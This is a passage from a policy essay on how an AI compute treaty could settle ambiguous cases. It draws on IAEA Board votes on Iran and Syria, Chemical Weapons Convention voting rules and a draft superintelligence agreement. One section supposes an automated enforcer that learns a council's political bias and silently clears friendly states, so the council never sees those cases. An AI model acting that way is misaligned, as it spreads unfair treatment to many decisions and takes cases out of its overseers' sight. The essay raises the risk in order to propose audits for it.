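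Paragraph 19 covers cases in which a state may have hidden the evidence. According to a review of the negotiations quoted in *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act even when it could not definitively find non-compliance. An AI treaty could include a similar rule. If the developer in the four-run case had withheld its logs, the council could act on the refusal without having to prove that the run exceeded the cap.

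The Board has 35 member governments, each with one vote. Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced state from that region. All the IAEA's members elect another 22 by region. Elected members serve two years, and most cannot stand again immediately. The states the Board picks serve one year but can be picked again indefinitely, so the United States, Russia and China are in effect permanent members. Article VI does not stop a member from voting on its own case.

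Most Board decisions need only a majority of those present and voting. Abstentions don't count, so fewer than half of the members can decide for the whole Board. In June 2011, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six.

### "Non-compliance" has no agreed definition

The Statute uses the word "non-compliance" without defining it, and the word does not appear in the NPT or INFCIRC/153. Carlson reports that no accepted definition exists elsewhere either, and calls this surprising given how much depends on the word.

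Carlson reads non-compliance as a material breach, one that violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. He infers this partly because the Board reports non-compliance to the Security Council. The Council deals with threats to peace, so he reasons that the drafters cannot have wanted the Board to send it every minor breach, such as a late form. On this reading, non-compliance includes both using nuclear material for a weapon and refusing to cooperate with inspectors. A more literal reader would count every broken obligation, because inspectors must report "any" non-compliance.

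The term "diversion" raises a similar problem. The agency's 2001 glossary described it as removing declared material from a facility under safeguards. Carlson thinks this is too narrow, because a state could then escape the rule by never declaring the material. He would count any use for a prohibited purpose as diversion. He also notes that INFCIRC/153 refers to diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find a bomb. The Board must still think diversion is more likely than not, and must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

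A vague term can be useful when every case is unusual, but Article XII.C requires the Board to report any finding of non-compliance. Governments that don't want a report therefore have a reason to read "non-compliance" narrowly, and governments that want more pressure on the state have a reason to read it broadly. The same would happen under an AI treaty if every breach of the cap meant deleting the model. Council members who thought this too harsh for a developer that had disclosed everything would be tempted to rule that the four jobs were four separate runs. That ruling would also protect later developers who deserved no sympathy.

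### Iran, Syria, South Korea and Egypt

The Board has voted on two states since 2005 in cases of this kind.

| Date | State | For | Against | Abstained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran | 22 | 1 | 12 | Non-compliance; report postponed |
| February 2006 | Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported to the Security Council |
| June 2011 | Syria | 17 | 6 | 11 | Non-compliance; reported |
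| June 2025 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 11 | Non-compliance; report postponed |
| June 2026 | Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | 2025 finding recalled; report postponed again |
| September 2026 | Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported to the Security Council |

The first Iranian case concerned nuclear material and enrichment work that Iran had hidden from inspectors for many years. In the Syrian case, Israeli aircraft destroyed a desert building in 2007, and Syria then cleared the site. The Director General concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board accepted "very likely" as sufficient, which fits Carlson's standard of more likely than not.

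The second Iranian case began with traces of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared. According to the Board's resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board had told Iran in five resolutions that it was "essential and urgent" to cooperate. In June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 constituted non-compliance, and found separately, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not rule out diversion. China, Russia and Burkina Faso cast the three votes against the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

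South Korea and Egypt had also done undeclared work, but the Board made no finding against either. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it close to weapons grade, and had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. In November 2004 the Board's chair recorded serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea was cooperating. Egypt had failed to declare some uranium and several experiments, partly because, it said, it was unsure what its agreement required. The Board discussed the case in March 2005 and again adopted no resolution.

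### Facts or politics

The facts explain much of why the Board treated Iran and South Korea differently. South Korea came forward, opened its laboratories and had only tiny quantities of nuclear material. The 2025 resolution describes years of inaccurate explanations from Iran and extensive "sanitization" of the sites. Paragraph 19 makes cooperation relevant because it requires the Board to weigh how much assurance it has. If Carlson is right that non-compliance means a material breach, the Board had to judge how serious each case was, and a consistent body would reach different outcomes for serious and minor cases.

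Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, is a prominent critic of the Board's record. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks Article XII.C into steps, from the inspectors' report to the Board's formal finding, and calls it essential to be clear about what non-compliance is and how the IAEA should identify it. In this view, South Korea and Egypt had plainly broken their safeguards agreements, and the Board should have found them non-compliant and reported both to the Security Council, if only for information. By the same reasoning, the small quantities involved and the states' good behaviour were reasons for the Security Council not to act, but they did not excuse the Board from making the finding.

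Romania is a difficult case for the Board's defenders. Carlson lists six states that the Board had found in non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In Romania, a new government revealed that the old dictatorship had secretly separated a very small amount of plutonium, and it invited inspectors in. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1992 without suggesting punishment. South Korea, which is not on the list, also came forward after separating a very small amount of plutonium. A defender could say that Romania's former rulers had wanted a bomb, or that its new government had no objection to the report. But if the second explanation is right, the outcome depended on the accused state's wishes rather than on a legal test.

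Politics also seems to have influenced the votes. Russia and China abstained when the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, voted to report it in 2006, and opposed every resolution in the table from 2011 onwards. Their relations with the West changed over that period, while the legal standard stayed the same. This doesn't show that the findings were wrong, since a government can vote for a correct finding for selfish reasons.

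Both sides therefore have a case, and the record is too small to show which is right. The Board has dealt with about nine serious cases in thirty-five years, and they differ in quantity, concealment, cooperation and alliances all at once. There is also little to examine, because the Board meets in private and publishes no dissenting opinions. In 2025, journalists had to learn the vote from diplomats. A body that published its reasons in every case, including those that ended without a finding, would let critics point out any inconsistency and defenders respond.

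### After the June 2025 finding

DW reported that Iran responded to the finding the same day by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board's resolution had not authorised force and expressly supported a diplomatic solution. But a state attacked within a day of a finding against it is unlikely to regard the body that made the finding as neutral.

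Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran took no steps to carry them out and ended the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. A wider war began in February 2026, and Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again.

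Meanwhile, the Board kept postponing the report to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech introducing the September 2026 resolution, lists a postponement at nearly every regular meeting from June 2025 to June 2026, each meant to give Iran time to change course. Speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, it argued that the Statute required the Board to report. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* had made the same argument in an earlier dispute over Iran, citing the word "shall" in Article XII.C. But the four governments had drafted the June 2025 resolution that postponed the report. They had used the report as a bargaining tool, and after the bargaining failed, they argued that it was mandatory.

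The Board voted for the report on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, compared with less than five months in 2006. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, says that the Security Council is unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it. After the 2006 report, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a succession of sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Iran jointly declared that the new report "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, but the European Union, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, called it crucial to the Board's credibility.

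By late November 2026 the report had not restored access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the Director General's November report, which says the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. Before the war of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and much of it remains unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

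The Board's design is not to blame for all of this. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran's stated reason for refusing is that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack. A fully independent tribunal would have met the same refusal. The delays before the bombing are better evidence against the Board, which spent about five years telling Iran that cooperation was urgent before it made a finding. If an AI enforcer had to wait that long for a ruling on what "run" means, the technology it polices would have changed several times by then.

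### A board, a tribunal or a panel of experts

A treaty's drafters could have the enforcer refer ambiguous cases to a board like the IAEA's, a standing tribunal of judges, or a panel of engineers and other specialists.

| | Board of governments | Standing tribunal | Panel of technical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if members agree, years if they don't | Months to years | Weeks for a narrow question |
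| Independence | Low: members vote on instructions | High once appointed, but states control appointments | Depends on who employs the experts |
| Expertise | Diplomacy, with help from staff | Law | Engineering |
| Readiness to obey | High when the powerful members agree | Lower when security is at stake | Likely on measurements, doubtful on disputed meanings |

A board's speed depends on whether its members want a decision. The IAEA Board usually meets every quarter, but the Statute allows it to meet at any time, so its rules did not require the five years it took over Iran. Judges are slower on average, but they can't postpone a case just because talks are going well. The EU Court of Justice takes nearly a year and a half to decide an ordinary reference, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, took more than two years to decide Nicaragua's complaint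 about American support for rebels in the 1980s. An expert panel could answer the four-run question fastest, since the facts are agreed and only the meaning of one word is in dispute.

Judges are the most independent of the three once they are in office, but governments can choose whom to appoint or block appointments altogether. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body could hear no new appeals after December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A treaty could avoid this by letting judges stay on until they are replaced, or by letting an outsider fill vacancies. Paragraph 22 of INFCIRC/153 gives an outsider this role in arbitration. The agency and the state each name an arbitrator, and those two elect a third. If one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, either side may ask the President of the ICJ to do it.

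Under paragraph 22, the three arbitrators can make binding decisions on what the agreement means or how it applies, by a vote of two to one if necessary, but they may not hear a dispute about a finding under paragraph 19 or about the action the Board takes on it. The drafters accepted a tribunal for ordinary disagreements and kept the most serious decision for governments. The Statute also allows the ICJ to settle disputes about the Statute itself, and the Board may ask it for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly agrees. Neither route has produced a definition of "non-compliance".

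Different parts of a referred case need different expertise. Engineers know whether continuing from saved weights saves as much computing as the rival state claims, and whether developers ordinarily call the result one run. Lawyers are better equipped than engineers to decide whether a treaty's purpose should override ordinary usage, but they may not notice that a proposed rule is easy to evade. The best-informed engineers may also work for the developers they would be judging, or hope to. The IAEA's Statute usefully forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, but it also puts the Director General under the Board's control.

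States obey powerful boards more readily than weak ones, mainly because the members of a powerful board can enforce its decisions. When Russia and China sided with the West in 2006, Iran faced sanctions from the whole Security Council. Without their support, even a larger Board majority than the one in 2025 had little effect. A tribunal cannot enforce its own rulings. After the ICJ ruled against the United States in the Nicaragua case in 1986, the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

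An AI enforcer would partly change this problem, because it would apply a ruling without waiting for anybody to agree. The losing state could still shut off the meters, withhold its logs or leave the treaty, so compliance still depends on whether that state would rather accept an unwelcome ruling than lose the agreement. The state will find the ruling easier to accept if it helped choose the people who made it and can see their reasons.

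A board would be especially weak in an AI treaty dominated by two powers. If the United States and China each brought friendly governments onto a board of 35, every contested vote would depend on the few members in neither camp, and both powers would put pressure on those members' governments. The chair of a three-member tribunal like the one in paragraph 22 also has the deciding vote when the two appointed arbitrators disagree. But both arbitrators have to accept the chair, or an outsider appoints one, and the chair decides on legal argument rather than on instructions from a government.

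### Experts for the meaning, governments for the consequence

A treaty can divide the decisions between two bodies. A small standing panel of lawyers and engineers would decide what the text means and whether the agreed facts amount to a breach. A board of governments would then decide how to respond to the breach, but could not revise the panel's interpretation.

In the four-run case, the panel would rule that the four linked jobs were a single run that exceeded the cap by 60 per cent. It would also report facts that bear on how serious the breach was, such as the developer's full disclosure. The board could then choose any response, including none. Board members who sympathised with the developer could argue for doing nothing without claiming that the jobs were four separate runs. The enforcer would take the meaning of "run" from the panel and the penalty from the board, and record them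 separately.

The division would have helped in South Korea's case. A panel could have found that undeclared enrichment breached the agreement, and the Board could have decided that the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation made any penalty pointless. South Korea would have lost some reputation, but other states would have known that small secret experiments were breaches, and nobody could have cited the outcome as proof that they were allowed.

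The IAEA's rules already provide for part of this arrangement. Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" and leaves the formal finding to the Board. In 2025 the Director General supplied the facts and the Board declared that they constituted non-compliance. The Board also left fifteen months between the finding and the report. But separating the two votes does little good when the same governments take both, as they did here, because each government can still weigh the consequence when it votes on the finding.

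Panel members who know that the board will impose a harsh penalty may still distort their interpretation to prevent it. The treaty can reduce this temptation by giving the board a wide choice of responses, including none. A compulsory penalty would bring back the problem that Article XII.C creates, because the panel would be choosing the penalty whenever it interpreted the text. It is also hard to decide which body should judge seriousness, which is partly a legal question and partly a policy one. If the treaty used a term such as "material breach", which is how Carlson reads "non-compliance", the panel would again be deciding how bad the conduct was. It would be cleaner to define a breach as any violation of the text, however small, and let the board judge how serious it is.

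Governments may also refuse to bind themselves in advance to a panel's reading on a matter of national security, and paragraph 22 suggests that many would. As a safeguard, the parties could keep a joint power to restate what a clause means, as long as using it required broad agreement and changed the rule for every state, not only the one under judgment. In their statement, Russia, China and Iran complained that the Board had politicised a technical matter, which is mildly encouraging. They may have made this argument because it was convenient, but a government that has made it will find it somewhat awkward to object when a treaty gives technical questions to specialists.

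The arrangement would also fail if the board never acted on the panel's findings, because developers would then treat the cap as optional, however clear its meaning. The treaty should therefore set a modest response that takes effect automatically if the board does nothing, such as publishing the finding and inspecting the developer more often. This would put only weak pressure on developers, but governments could not postpone it for fifteen months.

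For most AI treaties, the divided design is the best of the four. People who can explain their reasoning interpret the treaty, and the governments that would bear any retaliation decide whether to risk it. *Treaty-Following AI* takes a partly similar approach by proposing an arbitral or adjudicatory body to guide how AI agents interpret the treaty. A pure tribunal may suit a treaty among friendly states with small penalties, where a board would only add delay. A pure board makes sense only if the parties cannot accept any outside interpretation, and in that case the enforcer will probably learn very little from the board's rulings.

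### What an enforcer would learn from uneven rulings

Suppose a council has ruled on 40 split training runs with similar facts. It found a breach in only one of the 20 that involved states friendly to its majority, but in 18 of the 20 that involved less popular states. An enforcer that forecasts the council's rulings from past cases would learn this pattern, regardless of how the text is worded.

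If the enforcer can see which state is involved, it will put the probability of a breach at about 5 per cent for a friendly state and 90 per cent for an unpopular one. Under the earlier thresholds, it clears a state when that probability is below 10 per cent and sanctions it when the probability is above 97.5 per cent. It would therefore clear every friendly state without telling the council, and refer every unpopular one. The bias would spread from the council's 40 rulings to thousands of automatic decisions, and would be harder to notice because the council would no longer see the cases that might expose it.

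An enforcer that cannot see the state's identity would put the probability at 19 in 40, or about 48 per cent, for every state. It would refer every split run, and would still do so after 400 more rulings of the same kind, because the rulings contained no rule for it to find. The parties might wrongly conclude that the enforcer was slow to learn. If the council had found a breach in all 40 cases, the forecast would have risen close to certainty and most referrals would have stopped.

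The two failures look different in the referral data. In the first, states with similar conduct have very different referral rates, and one group's cases disappear from the council's list. In the second, the referral rate for a familiar question stays flat even though the council keeps answering it. A flat rate can also mean that developers keep changing their methods, so auditors should check whether the later cases differ in substance from the earlier ones.

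Auditors can test for bias directly by changing only the state's name in the file and rerunning the forecast. They can also measure how much the name improves the forecast. In the example, an enforcer given each state's group could predict 37 of the 40 rulings correctly, while one without that information could predict at most 21. Such a large gap suggests that the council is deciding by identity, but doesn't prove it, because a name can stand for a legitimate difference. For example, the unpopular states might all have hidden their logs in the past. Auditors should first add such facts to the anonymous file, then check whether the name still improves the forecast.

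This test needs many comparable rulings, and the IAEA's nine or so cases are far too few. The Board's formal findings would also mislead an enforcer trained only on them, because they cover Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria but omit South Korea and Egypt, whose cases the Board closed without a resolution. The enforcer would learn that undeclared nuclear work always leads to a finding of non-compliance, and would confidently misjudge the next state that admits to a minor breach. A council should issue a ruling on every question it receives, even if the ruling is that there was no breach or that the case was too minor to pursue.

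The enforcer should not be allowed to repeat the panel's inconsistencies in its own decisions. When two rulings conflict on facts it cannot tell apart, it should refer the next such case to the panel, attach both rulings, and ask which one governs. The panel would then have to name the fact that separates them, such as concealment, or overrule one of them.

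## Voting rules and deadlines: the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council

Any council that hears referred cases will sometimes split, and the voting rule then decides the outcome. An even split clears the accused state if a finding of breach needs two-thirds of the votes, but leaves it in breach if the finding stands unless two-thirds vote to reject it. Negotiators therefore decide the result of every future deadlock when they choose the rule, usually before anyone knows who will benefit.

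The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, contains both kinds of rule. It bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. All the parties meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41 governments for two-year terms. *Article VIII The Organization* requires the Technical Secretariat, where inspectors and other staff work, to inform the Council of any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it could not clear up with the state concerned. An AI enforcer that refers a case would be acting much like the Secretariat.

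### An inspection that goes ahead unless the Council stops it

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another party's territory. The party sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat. The Director-General checks that the request is in proper form and begins preparing a team. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. It must give the team access, though it may shield equipment and papers unrelated to the Convention.

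The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. They cannot refuse it because they believe the accused state is probably innocent, since the inspection is meant to determine that. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. If the Council has not reached a decision within the 12 hours, the inspection proceeds.

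An accused state gets most of its protection after the inspection. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council must consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. A finding of breach needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, as do other matters of substance. The drafters therefore made it hard both to stop an inspection and to find a breach. This is sensible, because a needless inspection takes some time and causes some embarrassment, while a wrongful finding can deprive a state of its rights under the treaty.

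The test-ban treaty has the opposite rule. Its Executive Council must vote for an inspection, so an inspection does not take place if the members are evenly split.

### One split vote under both rules

Suppose one Council member asks to inspect a chemical plant on another member's territory. The two states cannot vote, which leaves 39 members. Twenty want the inspection, 14 think the request is abusive, and five abstain.

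| Rule | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members object | 31 against | 14 against | Inspection |
| Needs approval by two-thirds of all members | 28 for | 20 for | No inspection |
| Needs approval by a majority of all members | 21 for | 20 for | No inspection |
| Needs approval by a majority of those voting | 18 for | 20 for | Inspection |

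The Convention uses the first rule. The other three reverse it by requiring a majority for action, but they produce different results because they treat the five abstentions differently. An abstention helps the inspectors under the first rule, has the same effect as a vote against them under the second and third, and has no effect under the fourth, which resembles the IAEA Board's voting rule. Governments often abstain to avoid offending a powerful state, so negotiators should decide in advance whom abstentions will help.

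The first two rules let a minority decide. Nine of the 39 members can let an inspection go ahead by not voting against it. If approval required two-thirds of all members, 12 could block an inspection by not voting for it. In an AI treaty dominated by two powers, each power could probably find a dozen friendly governments. With their support, it could block inspections of itself under the approval rule or get its rival inspected under the Convention's rule.

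### Why nobody had used it

Trapp and Tang (2021) report in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* that, in the Convention's first 24 years, no party had requested a challenge inspection or used the Council's formal procedure for clarifying a doubtful situation. Some had raised their concerns privately with the state in question, as the Convention encourages.

Trapp and Tang, who were technical advisers in the negotiations, suggest several reasons for governments' reluctance to make formal requests. A request is an open accusation, and some governments have called challenge inspections a measure of last resort. The OPCW had also long preferred consensus, as the OPCW's *Executive Council* confirms, whereas a formal request for clarification leads to votes. Governments may also have worried about the implied link to sanctions.

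Britain had not asked for an inspection in Russia by 2021, even though it suspected Russia of violating the Convention. In 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain told the Council that Russia was implicated and had failed for years to declare parts of its chemical weapons programme, which Russia denied. But Britain asked the OPCW only to confirm which chemical the attacker had used.

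The 12-hour rule therefore looks strong as written, but its record shows little about how a divided Council would behave under it. The record does suggest that an easy vote is of little use if nobody dares to ask for it. An AI enforcer could sometimes remove that obstacle. It would refer a case when its uncertainty passed a threshold that the parties had set in advance, so no government would have to accuse another. Referrals at a party's request would still carry the stigma of an accusation, which is another reason to let the enforcer's uncertainty trigger most referrals.

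### The Council's other powers, and the Syrian case

When the Council doubts a state's compliance, it consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem by a fixed date. It can also inform all the parties, make recommendations to the Conference, and take grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If the state misses the date, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* lets the Conference suspend the state's rights on the Council's recommendation. The Conference can also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but it can't expel a member.

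The Conference counts votes differently from the Council. If members don't reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours and try to broker an agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide the matter, so abstentions don't count.

Governments used most of these powers against Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria declared, but reports of new attacks appeared in early 2014. As Trapp and Tang recount, the Director-General then set up two special teams through negotiations with the Syrian government. One investigated whether anybody had used chemical weapons, and the other looked for gaps in Syria's declaration. Neither team had a mandate to name the attackers.

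In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The body blamed Syrian forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. The Council renewed its mandate once. In November 2017 Russia, which was fighting on Syria's side, vetoed a further one-month extension, and the mandate ended that evening. The veto worked only because the mandate expired unless the Council renewed it. If the mandate had instead lasted until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

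Britain and its supporters then turned to the Conference, where nobody has a veto. Any member can force a special session with the support of a third of the members. In June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Some of the opponents wanted to protect Syria. Others argued that the Convention had never given the OPCW the power to assign blame, or feared that the Director-General would have too much power. The vote therefore also settled a dispute about what the treaty allowed. Trapp and Tang regard the decision as valid unless a party challenges it through the Convention's dispute procedure.

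In April 2020 the new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, three voted against and nine abstained. The motion needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained.

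In the same decision, the Council recommended that the Conference act under Article XII if Syria missed the deadline. It therefore did not need to win 28 votes again in the autumn, when some members might have wanted to give Syria more time. By contrast, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not approve a report to the Security Council until a separate vote in September 2026.

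Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in either body. The 87 votes were 85 per cent of those cast for or against, but came from only 45 per cent of the OPCW's members. Under the Council's rule of two-thirds of all members, the suspension would have needed 129 votes and would have failed.

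The suspension came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah. Most of that time passed before the new team reported, and for much of it no international body had both the mandate and the staff to name a culprit. The Council and the Conference then took a year to act. A short voting deadline would have saved little time, because the main delay was in creating a body with the power to identify who was responsible.

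The suspension did not make Syria open its sites. In November 2023 the Conference also recommended that members restrict exports that could help Syria make chemical weapons. The suspension was still in force when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to destroy any remaining chemical weapons, and in 2025 OPCW teams began to visit suspected sites with their help. The change of government achieved more than the suspension had, which is a reason to expect little from a council's findings when a government is determined to defy them, even if the voting rule is well designed.

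### Nineteen years to interpret "law enforcement"

The Syrian dispute was mainly about facts, but the Convention has also produced a long dispute about its meaning, in which the facts were clear enough. In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days, Russian forces pumped a chemical aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Such drugs act on the central nervous system, and the dose that knocks one person out can stop another from breathing.

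The Convention permits toxic chemicals for several purposes, including "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", as long as their types and quantities are consistent with the purpose. It separately defines riot control agents as chemicals, such as tear gas, whose irritant or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Fentanyl does not meet that definition, which raises the question of whether the Moscow operation was lawful.

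One reading relies on the word "including". If riot control is only one kind of law enforcement, police may sometimes use other chemicals, and rescuing hostages is clearly police work. The other reading relies on the condition about types and quantities. Nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a crowded room inhales, so a drug whose lethal dose is close to the dose that causes sleep is not a suitable type for law enforcement. Supporters of this reading also feared that armies could develop new weapons by calling them police equipment. The text supports both readings, and an AI enforcer could have defended either one well and with confidence.

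Nobody had to answer the question in 2002. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes* tells parties that disagree about interpretation to consult each other. They can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The Council may offer its help and recommend a time limit, and the Council or the Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Article XIV sets no fixed deadline and gives a single party no way to force a binding answer. By contrast, a party that suspects a hidden weapon can have inspectors on their way within hours.

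The discussion moved slowly. Switzerland and a few other states raised the subject at the OPCW in the following years, without result. In 2013 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that police should not use toxic chemicals as weapons, except for riot control agents. Australia pressed the narrower point about aerosols at the Conference from 2014, and a growing group of states joined it. In March 2021 the Council recommended a text to the Conference, which adopted it that December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, at the annual session summarised in The Trench's *OPCW*. Under the decision, the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

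The answer came 19 years after the siege and seven years after Australia took up the question. It is also narrow, since it covers aerosols but not, for example, darts, and leaves open which other chemicals the police may use.

It is unclear how far the answer binds a state that voted against it. The Convention allows the Conference to decide questions within the treaty's scope, but does not expressly make the Conference's readings of the text binding on every party. Russia and nine other states opposed the decision, so it may not count as the kind of later agreement that the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider. In a 2014 case about whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions as such an agreement when some parties had not supported them, including Japan, whose conduct was in dispute. Russia could make the same argument. A formal amendment would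 have avoided the problem, but a single negative vote can block an amendment.

The decision still matters considerably because it gives its 85 supporters a common standard for judging the next use, and a government that ordered one would have trouble claiming that the law was unclear. But an AI enforcer needs to know whether to apply a ruling to a state that rejected it. An AI treaty should therefore make rulings on what it means binding on all parties, including those that voted against them or abstained.

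### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people. Their draft agreement would ban large training runs and place most AI chips under monitoring. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China.

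Article XI of the draft covers "ambiguous situations" and possible breaches. Any party can raise a concern with another party, while informing the Council and the head of the technical body. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the first party may ask the Council to adjudicate.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence agreement |
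|---|---|---|
| First answer from the questioned state | 10 days | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |
| If the answer is inadequate | Further clarification, possibly with a group of experts; after 60 days, a request for a special session of the Conference | Executive Council may adjudicate; no deadline |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object within 12 hours | Needs consensus in the Council; access within 24 hours of its decision |

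Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of ten because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They concede that the pace of innovation makes it hard to determine violations in a reasonable time. They want the process to be fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres.

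The deadlines, however, apply only to the state that answers, not to the Council's decision. If the answer is late or empty, the other side can only complain to the Council, which acts only by consensus. If an American complaint concerned a Chinese data centre, China could block both the inspection and the finding, because the draft doesn't exclude a member from voting on its own case. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the Convention's rule on deadlock. Under that rule, neither government could take part in the decision, so nobody would be left to vote against the inspection and it would go ahead.

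Scher and colleagues chose this design because they expect no agreement to work unless both powers support it, and they keep the Council small so that it can act and adapt quickly. Each power would also run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body collects, so it would still have other information if an inspection were blocked. If the Council deadlocked, a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could still take protective action as a last resort, and the Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. A disagreement between the two members could therefore leave the decision to whichever government is willing to use force.

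*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a related book, proposes a Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and a majority can approve an inspection. A developer may proceed with a reported training run if the agency does not respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, so the rule mainly protects developers when the agency does not respond at all.

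In both versions, the head of the agency can tighten a limit on computing at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This allows a fast response without giving one official permanent power. In the two-member Council, though, either government could end the change by withholding its approval, much as Russia ended the investigation in Syria.

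### A deadlock over the four training runs

The draft's definitions would help with the four-run case, in which a developer trains one model in four stages that each use 40 per cent of the cap. The draft caps a training run at 10^24 calculations, so each stage would use 4 × 10^23 and all four would use 1.6 × 10^24. It defines a run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which leaves unclear where one process ends and the next begins. But it also sets a lower cap of 10^23 for "post-training", meaning any run after the model's first general training.

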